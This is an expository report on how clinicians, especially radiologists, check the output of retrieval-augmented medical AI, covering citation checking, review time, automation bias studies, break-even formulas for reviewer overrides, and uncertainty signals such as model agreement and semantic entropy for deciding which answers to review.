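A reviewer who checks facts one at a time can also miss a contradiction between them. In the acne study, GPT-4o's advice to a woman who might be pregnant was to stop isotretinoin, a drug that can harm a fetus, after a positive pregnancy test, but its conclusion was to stop at once. The pharmacists considered it essential to stop immediately. GPT-4o marked all 13 claims it found as true and missed the inconsistency even when Ryan and colleagues asked for contradictions in a separate prompt. Yet its verdicts on 20 unconnected medical statements all matched the pharmacists'. A reviewer should therefore reread the whole answer after checking each claim.

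### Whether citations support their claims

Studies of medical AI do not all check citations for the same errors. *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* sorted the references in 40 treatment recommendations by whether each article existed on PubMed, existed elsewhere, had a slightly altered title or could not be found. This method catches invented papers but would miss a real paper that does not discuss the recommended treatment. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* lists both invented references and content attributed to the wrong reference as known problems.

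SourceCheckup, the method in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), directly tests whether cited sources support an answer. A language model writes questions from medical texts, and the systems being tested answer in two or three sentences with a web address for every medical fact. Another prompt splits each answer into statements, and a judge model labels each statement "found" or "not_found" in the source and gives its reasoning.

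Two design choices limit what a radiologist could learn from such a score. "Not found" covers both claims the source doesn't mention and claims it contradicts, although a contradiction is much more alarming. The prompt that splits the answer also skips statements about the answer's limitations. If a system wrote that the evidence for a protocol was weak, the method might not check that statement against the source.

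Vladika and colleagues measured how well software can find the right passage for a fact after an answer has been written. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o ranked the correct guideline passage first in 75% of cases and among the top three in 91.9%. A reviewer who opened only the first passage would therefore read the wrong one for about a quarter of the facts. In radiology, Weinert's *RadioGraphics* system sometimes found the right article but cited it inaccurately.

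A radiologist who finds no support for a claim in the first passage should check the next two before calling it unsupported. If none of the three supports it, the claim may still be correct, but the radiologist has to confirm it from another source.

### What the screen should show

The source's exact wording is the most useful thing to display next to the claim. A link to a manual of more than a hundred pages leaves the reader to find the relevant passage. A summary by the model is worse, because it can repeat the error in the answer. The reader also needs to see the text around the excerpt. In the metformin chapter, the rule for patients with acute kidney injury comes directly after the rule in the system's answer. If the software ended the excerpt between the two, the excerpt would fully support the answer but omit the rule that applied to the patient. A button that opens the neighbouring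 text would solve this.

The screen should show the excerpt with its edition, the date the section last changed, and the date the hospital loaded the document. If the metformin rule were labeled only "2024", a radiologist couldn't tell that the text is about a decade older. Showing whether a newer edition exists would also help, and the software can check this more easily for the few documents in a hospital's corpus than for thousands of articles.

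Showing whether a claim comes from the retrieved text or from the model's own knowledge is harder. A model produces both kinds of claim in the same way, and its own account of where a claim came from may be wrong. Software can still test whether any retrieved passage supports the claim. If none does, it can label the claim "no supporting passage found", but "from the model's knowledge" would be a guess. References are easier to check because the software has a list of everything it retrieved. It can mark any reference that is not on the list, such as the many that Llama produced itself in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

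What a citation shows also depends on when the system adds it. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, which concerns questions about hospital stays, compares three methods for citing single sentences in a patient's notes. The model can write the answer and citations together, add citations to a finished answer, or receive a selected set of sentences and answer only from those. When the model adds citations afterwards, the cited sentence may agree with a claim that the model took from its training. The reviewer can still check the claim against that sentence, but the citation doesn't show how the system reached the answer. Selecting the sentences first ties the answer more closely to them, but the model can't use an important sentence that wasn't selected.

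Finally, the screen should list the patient facts the system used, with the source of each, and the important ones it did not have. For the woman on metformin, the list could read "eGFR 38, from the question" and "acute kidney injury, not stated". The second entry might prompt the radiologist to check the record. To produce that entry, the software would have to turn the conditions in the retrieved rule into a checklist, which it could do here because the rule includes acute kidney injury. In the lung-nodule case, it could build the checklist only if the search retrieved the guideline's list of exclusions.

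### How long a check takes

The pharmacists in the acne study took an average of 18 minutes to find sources and check 16 claims, or just over a minute per claim. GPT-4o took 42 seconds for the whole text. At the pharmacists' speed, checking the four claims about metformin would take about four and a half minutes. The answers in Vladika and colleagues' study had a median of seven atomic facts, which would take about eight minutes to check. The tumour-board answers averaged 13, which would take nearly 15 minutes.

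Longer material takes even longer to check. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, evaluating and fact-checking the models' answers took 10 to 30 minutes per review in one dataset and 15 to 60 minutes in another. These times are for background questions in research reviews, so they are a poor guide to how long it takes to check a single clinical answer.

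None of these times comes from radiologists, so they could be too high or too low for a radiology department. A radiologist with the right excerpt on the screen would skip much of the searching that the pharmacists did. But the pharmacists were checking advice to an invented patient with a three-sentence history, while a radiologist may have to read years of notes to find out whether a rule applies.

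## How often reviewers notice wrong AI output

A radiologist who spends several minutes checking an answer can correct a mistake or change a right answer to a wrong one. Whether review helps overall depends on how often each happens.

### When review raises accuracy

Four rates determine the result:

- *e*, the error rate, is the share of the system's answers that are wrong.
- *d*, the detection rate, is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer recognises as wrong.
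- *c*, the repair rate, is the share of detected errors that the reviewer replaces with a right answer.
- *f*, the wrong-override rate, is the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects or alters, leaving a wrong answer in their place.

Review repairs a share *e*·*d*·*c* of all answers and spoils a share (1 − *e*)·*f*. It therefore raises accuracy only if

*e*·*d*·*c* > (1 − *e*)·*f*.

GPT-5 got about 12% of the main RaR questions wrong when it had the evidence reports. At that rate, a reviewer who repairs half of the errors (*d*·*c* = 0.5) would fix 60 of the 120 wrong answers in every 1,000. If the reviewer also makes more than 60 of the 880 correct answers wrong (6.8%), review lowers overall accuracy.

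The limit becomes stricter as the system improves:

| System's error rate | Break-even wrong-override rate (*d*·*c* = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 25% | 16.7% |
| 12% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

An error rate of 1% is realistic for some tasks. Eastern Eye's *AI could make medical scan reports twice as easy for patients* describes a University of Sheffield review of 38 studies, in which about 1% of the radiology reports that AI had rewritten in plain language contained errors. Rewriting a report is probably easier than answering a clinical question, but a reviewer who introduced errors into even one in 100 correct rewrites would do more harm than good.

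The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but a reviewer who catches the few dangerous ones may be worth having even if they also introduce some harmless ones. The formula also doesn't count rejecting a wrong answer as a benefit unless the reviewer finds the right one, although rejection alone can protect the patient if the doctor then asks a colleague. Similarly, wrongly rejecting a correct answer may only cause a delay if a second reader restores it.

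### Wrong suggestions on scans

Measuring *d* and *f* requires an experiment in which the researchers know which outputs are wrong. The closest experiments used scans, drafted reports or advice from a language model without retrieval, so they give only indirect evidence of how often radiologists detect wrong retrieval-augmented answers. There may be no published figure for that rate.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong. The last column of the table averages the published percentages,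 weighted by how many of those 40 mammograms each one covers.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Implied accuracy on 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Accepting every suggestion would have given an accuracy of 70%. By this estimate, review by the two less experienced groups made the ratings worse, and the most experienced radiologists improved them by about one percentage point. In the formula, *d*·*c* ranged from 20% to 46% and *f* from 18% to 20%.

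Dratsch and colleagues attribute the results to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence or one's own judgement should lead one to reject it. However, they compared correct and incorrect suggestions, so the figures do not show how many of the 12 mammograms the same radiologists would have misjudged unaided. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a real product.

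AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer study, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers interpreted 60 mammography cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. On those cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking also recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these cases, which is consistent with less scrutiny.

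Another 14 cases had no cancer, but the tool had marked something as suspicious. The readers' specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. The tool also displays a score for each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers. In a published example, a normal mammogram had three marks with scores of 10% to 35%, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two with the tool.

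A caution missing from a written answer is the closest parallel to a missed cancer, because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. If the parallel holds, reviewers will notice false statements more readily than omissions. That would make the errors in the lung-nodule and metformin answers harder to catch, since both left out something essential about the patient.

False alarms can also mislead people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the walls of brain arteries, on 20 MRI scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience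 protected readers more here than in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but each group contributed only 30 readings.

### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

The closest evidence on how radiologists review text answers comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists, who averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience, and gave each 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

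The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The first gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The third, called chain-of-thought, explained step by step how the findings led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice rather than inventing errors. The table gives ranges because the results also depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was right.

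| Format | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | Radiologists overrode a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 25–31% | 10–19% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 63–80% | 12–25% |
| Step by step | 80% | 30% | 6–9% |

When GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis or a step-by-step explanation, the radiologists chose a different diagnosis for about 70% of its wrong ones. This is much better than in the mammography experiments, but the figure includes radiologists who preferred another diagnosis without spotting any flaw in GPT-4's advice, so it is not quite a detection rate. The radiologists also had the images, which would not help a reviewer checking an answer about contrast media.

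Radiologists were also better at recognising errors than at correcting them. In the step-by-step group, GPT-4 was wrong in 20% of cases, and the radiologists rejected 70% of those wrong diagnoses, or 14% of all cases. They also overrode right diagnoses in 5% to 7% of all cases. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so this group must have corrected fewer diagnoses than it wrongly overrode. It therefore can't have corrected much more than half of the wrong diagnoses it rejected.

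The step-by-step format gave the best results. Radiologists who received it were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI and 7.2 points more often than those who received only a diagnosis. Some of this advantage may arise because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the format had no significant effect, although this left fewer cases in which the advice could make a difference. When they analyzed all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's errors, the step-by-step group still did significantly better. The 30% in the table comes from only four wrong diagnoses, each seen by 23 radiologists.

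Other medical studies suggest that wrong advice is harmful. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI. In a study of electrocardiograms cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

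*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a more favourable result from a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical language model from Google. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses and described many of them as mild. The paper concludes that cardiologists identify hallucinations most of the time and that doctor and model together make fewer errors. But the 6.5% leaves out any hallucinations the cardiologists missed, so calculating their detection rate would require an independent count of errors.

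### Overriding correct output

Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

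*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a multi-society statement, defines algorithmic aversion as the tendency to reject information from an algorithm. Past experience may contribute to it. A senior radiologist involved in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* noted that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software and might therefore distrust AI.

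According to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, the Northwell hospital group compared radiologists' reports from routine practice with an AI tool's findings in over 30,000 patients who had CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung arteries. The radiologists saw the tool's output and agreed with it in 98% of cases. They overrode it in the other 2%, and the tool was right in 23% of those cases.

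The radiologists thus overrode a correct result in about 0.5% of all patients and corrected a wrong one in about 1.5%, a net gain of roughly one percentage point. These figures exclude cases in which the radiologist and the tool made the same mistake. Errors are also easy to correct in this task because there are only two possible findings. Rejecting "no clot" means concluding "clot", so *c* = 1, but a radiologist who rejects an answer about an MRI protocol still has to work out the right protocol.

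### Editing drafted reports

Radiologists have begun to edit reports that AI drafts from the images, which is similar to reviewing text answers because the reviewer starts from finished prose. Aidoc, a company that sells AI software to hospitals, announced a preliminary study of First Read, its investigational drafting tool (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). Subspecialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 reports without knowing which ones their colleagues had written with the tool.

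| Scan | Significant discrepancies with First Read | Without First Read | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 2.4% | 4.4% | 45% |
| Chest X-ray | 3.3% | 4.8% | 31% |

The reviewers judged these discrepancies likely to be clinically important. On CT, the reduction is one fewer discrepancy per 50 reports. The blinding and the number of cases are strengths, but the results come from the company that makes the tool. If radiologists used the tool more often for straightforward scans, the comparison would also make it look better than it is.

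Even if the improvement is real, it does not show how well the radiologists checked the drafts. The error rate after review is

*e*·(1 − *d*·*c*) + (1 − *e*)·*f*.

If radiologists never made a correct draft wrong, a final error rate of 2.4% could mean that 4.8% of the drafts were wrong and radiologists corrected half of them, or that 2.4% were wrong and they corrected none. Aidoc would need to publish the error rate of the unedited drafts and the changes radiologists made to show which happened. In an earlier announcement, Aidoc (2026) lists automation bias among the known risks of using generative AI for reporting.

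A 2025 study led by Jonathan Huang of Northwestern University found that AI drafts of X-ray reports made documentation 15.5% more efficient with no loss of clinical accuracy (Morton, *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*). Mosaic Clinical Technologies claims larger gains of 27% for CT and 31% for X-rays in *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*. The company's chief medical AI officer gave a similar figure for X-rays but only 20% for CT in an interview (Hall, 2026, *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*).

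By contrast, Yesil (2026), in *AI medical reports increase doctor editing workloads*, claims that correcting the software's mistakes takes up the time clinicians save by using it. The article summarises a systematic review of 101 studies in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, none of which had a low risk of bias. Its only evidence on time is a brain MRI study in which AI cut the initial reading time from 61 to 53 seconds but increased the time spent editing the final impression, the summary at the end of a report. Yesil doesn't say how much editing time rose, so the claim that it cancelled out the eight seconds saved is unproven.

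A shorter review is useful only if the reviewer still catches the errors. Radiologists who accepted every draft without checking it would save the most time, so a hospital that measures review speed should also measure the share of errors that reviewers catch.

### Why rare errors are harder to notice

As a system improves, a larger share of a reviewer's objections are mistaken. Suppose a reviewer objects to half of all wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If 12% of the answers are wrong, then out of 1,000 answers the reviewer makes 60 justified objections and 44 mistaken ones. If only 1% are wrong, the reviewer makes 5 justified objections and about 50 mistaken ones. Most people would object less often after learning that nine out of ten of their objections were mistaken. They would then object to fewer right answers, but probably also to fewer wrong ones.

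Radiologists may adjust similarly when reading scans. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a reading list with an unusually high share of cancers may subconsciously change a radiologist's operating point, the level of suspicion at which they act. A list of AI answers with very few errors could shift it in the other direction.

A reviewer who checks ten answers a day from a system with a 1% error rate will see a wrong one about once every two working weeks. If they approve it, they may never find out it was wrong. They therefore get little practice in recognising errors and few reminders that errors occur.

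The experiments contained far more errors than this. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' second set and for 28 of the 60 cases in the eye-tracking study. GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong in 20% to 35% of the cases, depending on the format. Detection rates in a hospital with a good system could be lower than these studies suggest, although a radiologist whose decision affects a real patient may be more careful than a volunteer in an experiment.

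### Fluent text and citations

A language model's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones, so a reviewer doesn't get the hesitation or clumsy wording that often suggests a person is unsure. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but the studies it found had not tested this directly.

Spitzer and colleagues' results suggest that the form of an answer matters more than its length. The lists of five diagnoses averaged 209 words and the step-by-step explanations 189, yet radiologists followed wrong advice more than twice as often when it came as a list. They suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about diagnoses that aren't on it. A step-by-step explanation shows how the model connected the findings, so a radiologist can disagree with its reasoning.

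This may matter for RaR, whose reports also go through a list of options. The reports contain more evidence than GPT-4's short justifications, but they could still make an incomplete list look complete. Testing this would require reports that omit the right diagnosis.

Citations could make reviewers less likely to defer to an AI answer because they make it easier to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify. But a reviewer may also assume a cited claim is sound and not open the source. An experiment could separate these effects by giving reviewers the same wrong answers with no citations, with genuine citations, and with citations that don't support the claims. The experiments described above did not vary citations in this way.

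### Safeguards against over-acceptance

A common proposal is for reviewers to write down their own answer before they see the system's. The eye-tracking study gives this some support, because readers working unaided found 71% of the cancers that the tool missed. But they did those readings six weeks before the readings with AI, so the study did not test whether they would have kept to their own findings if they had seen the tool's output immediately afterwards.

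But answering first could reduce accuracy on questions where the system is usually right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions significantly improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. A reviewer who has committed to an answer may therefore resist good advice as well as bad. Reviewers could reduce this risk by first establishing the patient's details from the record, as in the metformin example, and leaving the medical question open until the system's answer appears.

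Software could instead highlight doubtful claims. RSNA (2024) reports that GPT-4 matched radiologists at detecting errors in radiology reports, so a language model can plausibly help with this. Dratsch has made a related suggestion, reported by RSNA, to show the probability of each output. But highlighting could lead reviewers to pay less attention to everything else, as they seemed to do in the eye-tracking study when the tool had not marked a cancer.

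Highlighting could cause reviewers to miss more errors overall, as an invented example shows. Suppose the software flags half of the false claims, roughly what Vladika and colleagues' fact-checker achieved on questions it had not been tuned for. A reviewer who finds 60% of false claims without highlighting now finds 90% of the flagged ones. If they also find half of the unflagged ones, their overall detection rate rises to 70%. If they find only a fifth of the unflagged ones, it falls to 55%, below the original 60%. A trial of highlighting therefore has to count the errors in unflagged claims separately.

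A hospital could also require reviewers to open each cited source before they approve an answer. Reviewers tend to defer more when an answer is harder to check, which suggests that showing them the cited passage helps. This isn't evidence that requiring a click makes them read the passage, and busy reviewers may learn to click without looking.

Explanations have the best experimental support of any remedy, but only in the step-by-step form that Spitzer and colleagues tested. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Spitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may differ from the process that produced its answer. Dratsch suggests teaching users how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions, but his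 mammography experiment tested neither measure.

A hospital could measure how often its own reviewers notice wrong answers by planting test errors. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes one way to create them. GPT-4 wrote simulated draft reports, the researchers inserted one to three errors into half of them, and three radiologists edited the drafts. A hospital could similarly mix wrong answers into the normal queue, as long as the software withdraws them before a doctor can act on them, even if the reviewer approves them. Reviewers would then encounter errors more often, which might keep them alert. The planted errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, since reviewers could catch obvious errors and still miss subtle ones.

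The hospital would need a fair number of test answers. If reviewers detect 25 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 36% to 64%. The wrong-override rate is harder to measure because it is small and requires answers that experts have already confirmed are correct. If reviewers wrongly override 35 of 500 such answers, the rate is 7%, with an interval of about 5% to 10%. If the system is wrong 12% of the time and reviewers fix half of its errors, the break-even wrong-override rate is 6.8%. That falls within the interval, so even 500 answers would not show whether the review was helping.

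## Deciding which answers are reviewed

A hospital can have a qualified person check every answer before use, check only the answers that an automated signal marks as doubtful, or audit a sample afterwards. Reviewing more answers takes more time and doesn't always make a system safer, because reviewers miss some errors and introduce others.

### Reviewer hours

In a hypothetical radiology department, doctors ask a retrieval-augmented system 200 questions a day, and it answers 10% of them wrong. Checking an answer takes four minutes, about as long as the pharmacists in the acne study would have needed to check four claims. Reviewers recognise half of the wrong answers they read.

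If reviewers read a share *r* of the *N* daily answers and spend *t* minutes on each, the work takes *N*·*r*·*t* / 60 hours. The number of wrong answers that reach a doctor unrecognised is

*N*·*e*·(1 − *s*·*d*),

where *e* and *d* are again the error rate and the detection rate, and *s* is the share of all wrong answers that reviewers get to read before use. With full review *s* is 1, and with an audit after use it is 0. The table assumes that the signal marks a quarter of the answers and that these include 80% of the wrong ones.

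| Regime | Answers read per day | Hours per day | Wrong answers recognised before use | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 200 | 13.3 | 10 | 10 |
| Answers marked as doubtful | 50 | 3.3 | 8 | 12 |
| Audit of 5% | 10 | 0.7 | 0 | 20 |

Reviewing every answer would occupy nearly two radiologists all day and still miss half of the errors. Reviewing only the answers that the signal flags would take a quarter of that time and catch eight errors a day instead of ten, assuming the signal flags 80% of the wrong answers. If it flagged the same number of answers at random, reviewers would see only a quarter of the wrong ones and catch two or three a day.

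The hours also depend on the four-minute figure, and such figures vary a lot. In *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent*, Busch, Kaibel and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier finding that doctors need 11.4 minutes to counsel a patient about contrast medium, or 5.7 hours for 30 patients. But in their own hospital, the median consultation before a CT took 195 seconds, or 1.6 hours for 30 patients. A department should time its own reviewers before choosing a regime.

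### Agreement among models

One way to find doubtful answers is to ask several models the same question and call a reviewer when they disagree. The best radiology data on this come from Farajiamiri and colleagues, who had 34 models answer 169 multiple-choice questions with and without a shared evidence report. Three measures describe the result for each question. Let *N* be the number of models, *n*(*o*) the number that chose option *o*, and *p*(*o*) = *n*(*o*)/*N*.

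**Entropy** measures how widely the answers are spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*o*) ln *p*(*o*).

It is 0 when all the models choose the same option and rises as they divide more evenly.

**Majority fraction** is the share of models that chose the most popular option:

*M* = max *n*(*o*) / *N*.

**Robustness** is the share of models that chose the right option:

*R* = number of models that were right / *N*.

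If 33 models choose option B and one chooses C, then *M* = 33/34 = 0.97 and *H* = 0.13. Robustness, *R*, is 0.97 if B is right and 0.03 if C is right, but *H* and *M* are the same in both cases. On a live question, a hospital can calculate only *H* and *M*, because calculating *R* requires knowing the right answer.

With the evidence report, median entropy fell from 0.48 to 0.13 and the median majority fraction rose from 0.85 to 0.97, so on a typical question the number of models outside the majority fell from five to one. Mean robustness rose from 0.74 to 0.81. But the majority was wrong on 20 questions with the report, compared with 16 without it. On one question, robustness fell by 0.74, meaning 25 fewer of the 34 models answered correctly.

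The counts of wrong majorities need a correction. The 65 board-style questions from Wind and colleagues have five options, but Farajiamiri and colleagues analysed only the four that both question sets share. On three questions the dropped option was the right answer, so the analysis would record a wrong majority even if every model was right. Many models probably did choose the dropped option, because the published median majority fraction for board-style questions with wrong majorities was 0.15 without the report, and the most popular of four options gets at least a quarter of the votes unless some models chose the fifth. Removing these three questions from both counts leaves 13 and 17, which is still an increase of four and could be due to chance (even if no question changed in the other direction, *P* = 0.125). But the models clearly came to agree much more without producing fewer wrong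 majorities.

Part of the extra agreement seems to come from the models reading the same text. When 15 of the models were also given plain retrieved passages, their median entropy fell from 0.70 to 0.57, but the share that answered correctly didn't rise significantly. A hospital that uses unaided models to set its threshold for "enough agreement" would therefore set it too low for models that share their evidence.

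Agreement among the models still helps identify wrong answers. With the report, the median share of models giving the majority answer was 97% when that answer was right and 59% when it was wrong. If a hospital reviewed every question on which fewer than 80% of the models agreed, the published quartiles imply that it would review about a quarter of the questions, or 42, including 17 of the 20 with wrong majority answers. It would miss the other three, on which at least 80% of the models gave the same wrong answer.

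Such a rule also directs reviewers to the questions where they are most likely to help. Roughly 40% of the majority answers in the reviewed group would be wrong, compared with 2% in the rest. If reviewers correct half of the errors they read, they can also change about 30% of the right answers to wrong ones before review does more harm than good. In the other group the limit is just over 1%, and few reviewers are likely to stay below it. On these figures, reviewing only the disputed answers might give better results than reviewing everything.

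A hospital would get a weaker signal than the study did. It is unlikely to run 34 models, and with three models the majority fraction can only be a third, two thirds or 1. The panel also ranged from very small models to some of the largest, so its disagreements partly reflect which questions are hard for weak models. Several models came from the same families, such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and related models tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-4o-mini wrote every report, so an error in a report reached all 34 models. A second system with its own search would be a more independent check, but the study didn't test that.

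Answer length did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With the report, right answers had a median length of 660 tokens and wrong ones 668 (*P* = 0.833).

### Uncertainty within one model

A model's stated confidence is easy to obtain but is a poor guide to which answers need review. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), three models answered simulated patients' questions about radiology reports and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Of the 12,000 answers, 131 contained clinically significant misinformation. The share of these errors given a confidence of 8 or higher was 100% for Grok, 94% for GPT-4o mini and 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers who read only answers with a confidence below 8 would miss most of the misinformation.

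Stated confidence did no better on X-rays of children's wrists. According to *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Gemini 1.5 Pro reported a confidence of 90 out of 100 for 99.4% of the images, and GPT-4o's average confidence was higher when it was wrong (65) than when it was right (56). These models are old now, and newer ones may give more accurate confidence scores, but a hospital should test those scores before relying on them.

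Some providers also disclose the probability that the model assigned to each token it wrote. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares these probabilities with stated confidence on 2,487 medical examination questions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Token probabilities scored better for every model, though for GPT-4o the score only improved from 0.10 to 0.09. The method suits examinations, where one token, such as "B", is the whole answer, but no single token contains the answer in a paragraph about contrast media.

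Another approach is to ask the same model the same question many times. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group the replies by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups, so that two wordings of one answer don't count as disagreement. They designed the method to detect arbitrary wrong answers, which they call confabulations, rather than errors that the model makes every time.

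Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tried a version of this on 706 questions about radiology images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered every question 15 times, at a setting that makes replies more varied. The same model then compared the replies in pairs and put two in the same group only if each implied the other. If *P*ᵢ is the share of replies in group *i*, the discrete semantic entropy is

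*DSE* = −Σ *P*ᵢ log₁₀ *P*ᵢ.

The entropy of a question's 15 replies ranges from 0, when they all mean the same thing, to log₁₀ 15 = 1.18, when they all differ in meaning. The researchers rejected questions with an entropy above 0.6 or, under a stricter threshold, above 0.3.

With the stricter threshold, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all 706 questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained. For GPT-4.1, the paper gives 63.8% on the 499 remaining questions, but its results for the two datasets combine to 68.3%, which also matches the gain it reports. The next table uses 68.3% and compares this signal with agreement among models. Marking a given share of questions at random would catch the same share of wrong answers.

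| Signal | Questions marked | Wrong answers marked |
|---|---|---|
| Under 80% agreement, 34 models (text) | about 25% | 85% |
| *DSE* above 0.3, GPT-4o (images) | 53% | 77% |
| *DSE* above 0.3, GPT-4.1 (images) | 29% | 50% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the first counts wrong majority answers, the others count one model's wrong answers, and the questions differed. Still, all three signals did clearly better than chance. The two GPT models differed so much at the same threshold that a hospital would have to set a separate threshold for each model, as Wienholt and colleagues recommend.

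On questions about what was abnormal in an image, which matter most to a radiologist, the filter rejected nearly every answer. The strict threshold raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 13.6% to 36.4%, but it left only 11 of the 125 questions, and GPT-4o still got seven of those wrong. GPT-4o also wrongly described an image as "Noncontrast MRI", and because that answer had an entropy of 0, the filter would have accepted it.

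A threshold of 0.3 is also much too lenient for yes-or-no questions. If a model says nine times that a patient can continue metformin and six times that she can't, the entropy is

−(9/15) log₁₀(9/15) − (6/15) log₁₀(6/15) = 0.29,

and the answer passes. Of all the ways to divide 15 replies between two answers, only eight against seven exceeds 0.3, and only just. A hospital would need a far lower limit for such questions, or could simply send any split to a reviewer.

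Wienholt and colleagues estimate that each question takes about six seconds and costs $0.72, most of which pays for comparing the replies. The invented department would spend $144 a day, much less than ten hours of a radiologist's time would cost. Long text answers would cost more to compare. They are also harder to group, because two answers can agree on the dose and disagree on the precautions, so it would make more sense to test each claim separately.

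### Uncertainty after retrieval

Adding retrieved text can distort these signals. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven uncertainty measures on general-knowledge questions with two small models, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. On one question set, Llama 2's average semantic entropy (calculated on a different scale from Wienholt's) fell from 4.86 without any document to 3.19 with the right one. It also fell, to 4.37, with an unrelated document. On questions where retrieval had turned a right answer into a wrong one, it fell from 4.15 to 3.55, which means the model became more consistent even as its answers became wrong.

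One proposed correction multiplies an answer's uncertainty score by a factor that depends mainly on whether the retrieved passage supports the answer. With the preferred settings, full support reduces the uncertainty to between a fifth and a third of its original value, and no support raises it by a fifth. For semantic entropy on the same questions, the correction raised the chance that a wrong answer scored as more uncertain than a right one from 64% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. However, the method relies on the passages being true. If the corpus contains an outdated guideline, the correction lowers the uncertainty of every answer that copies it.

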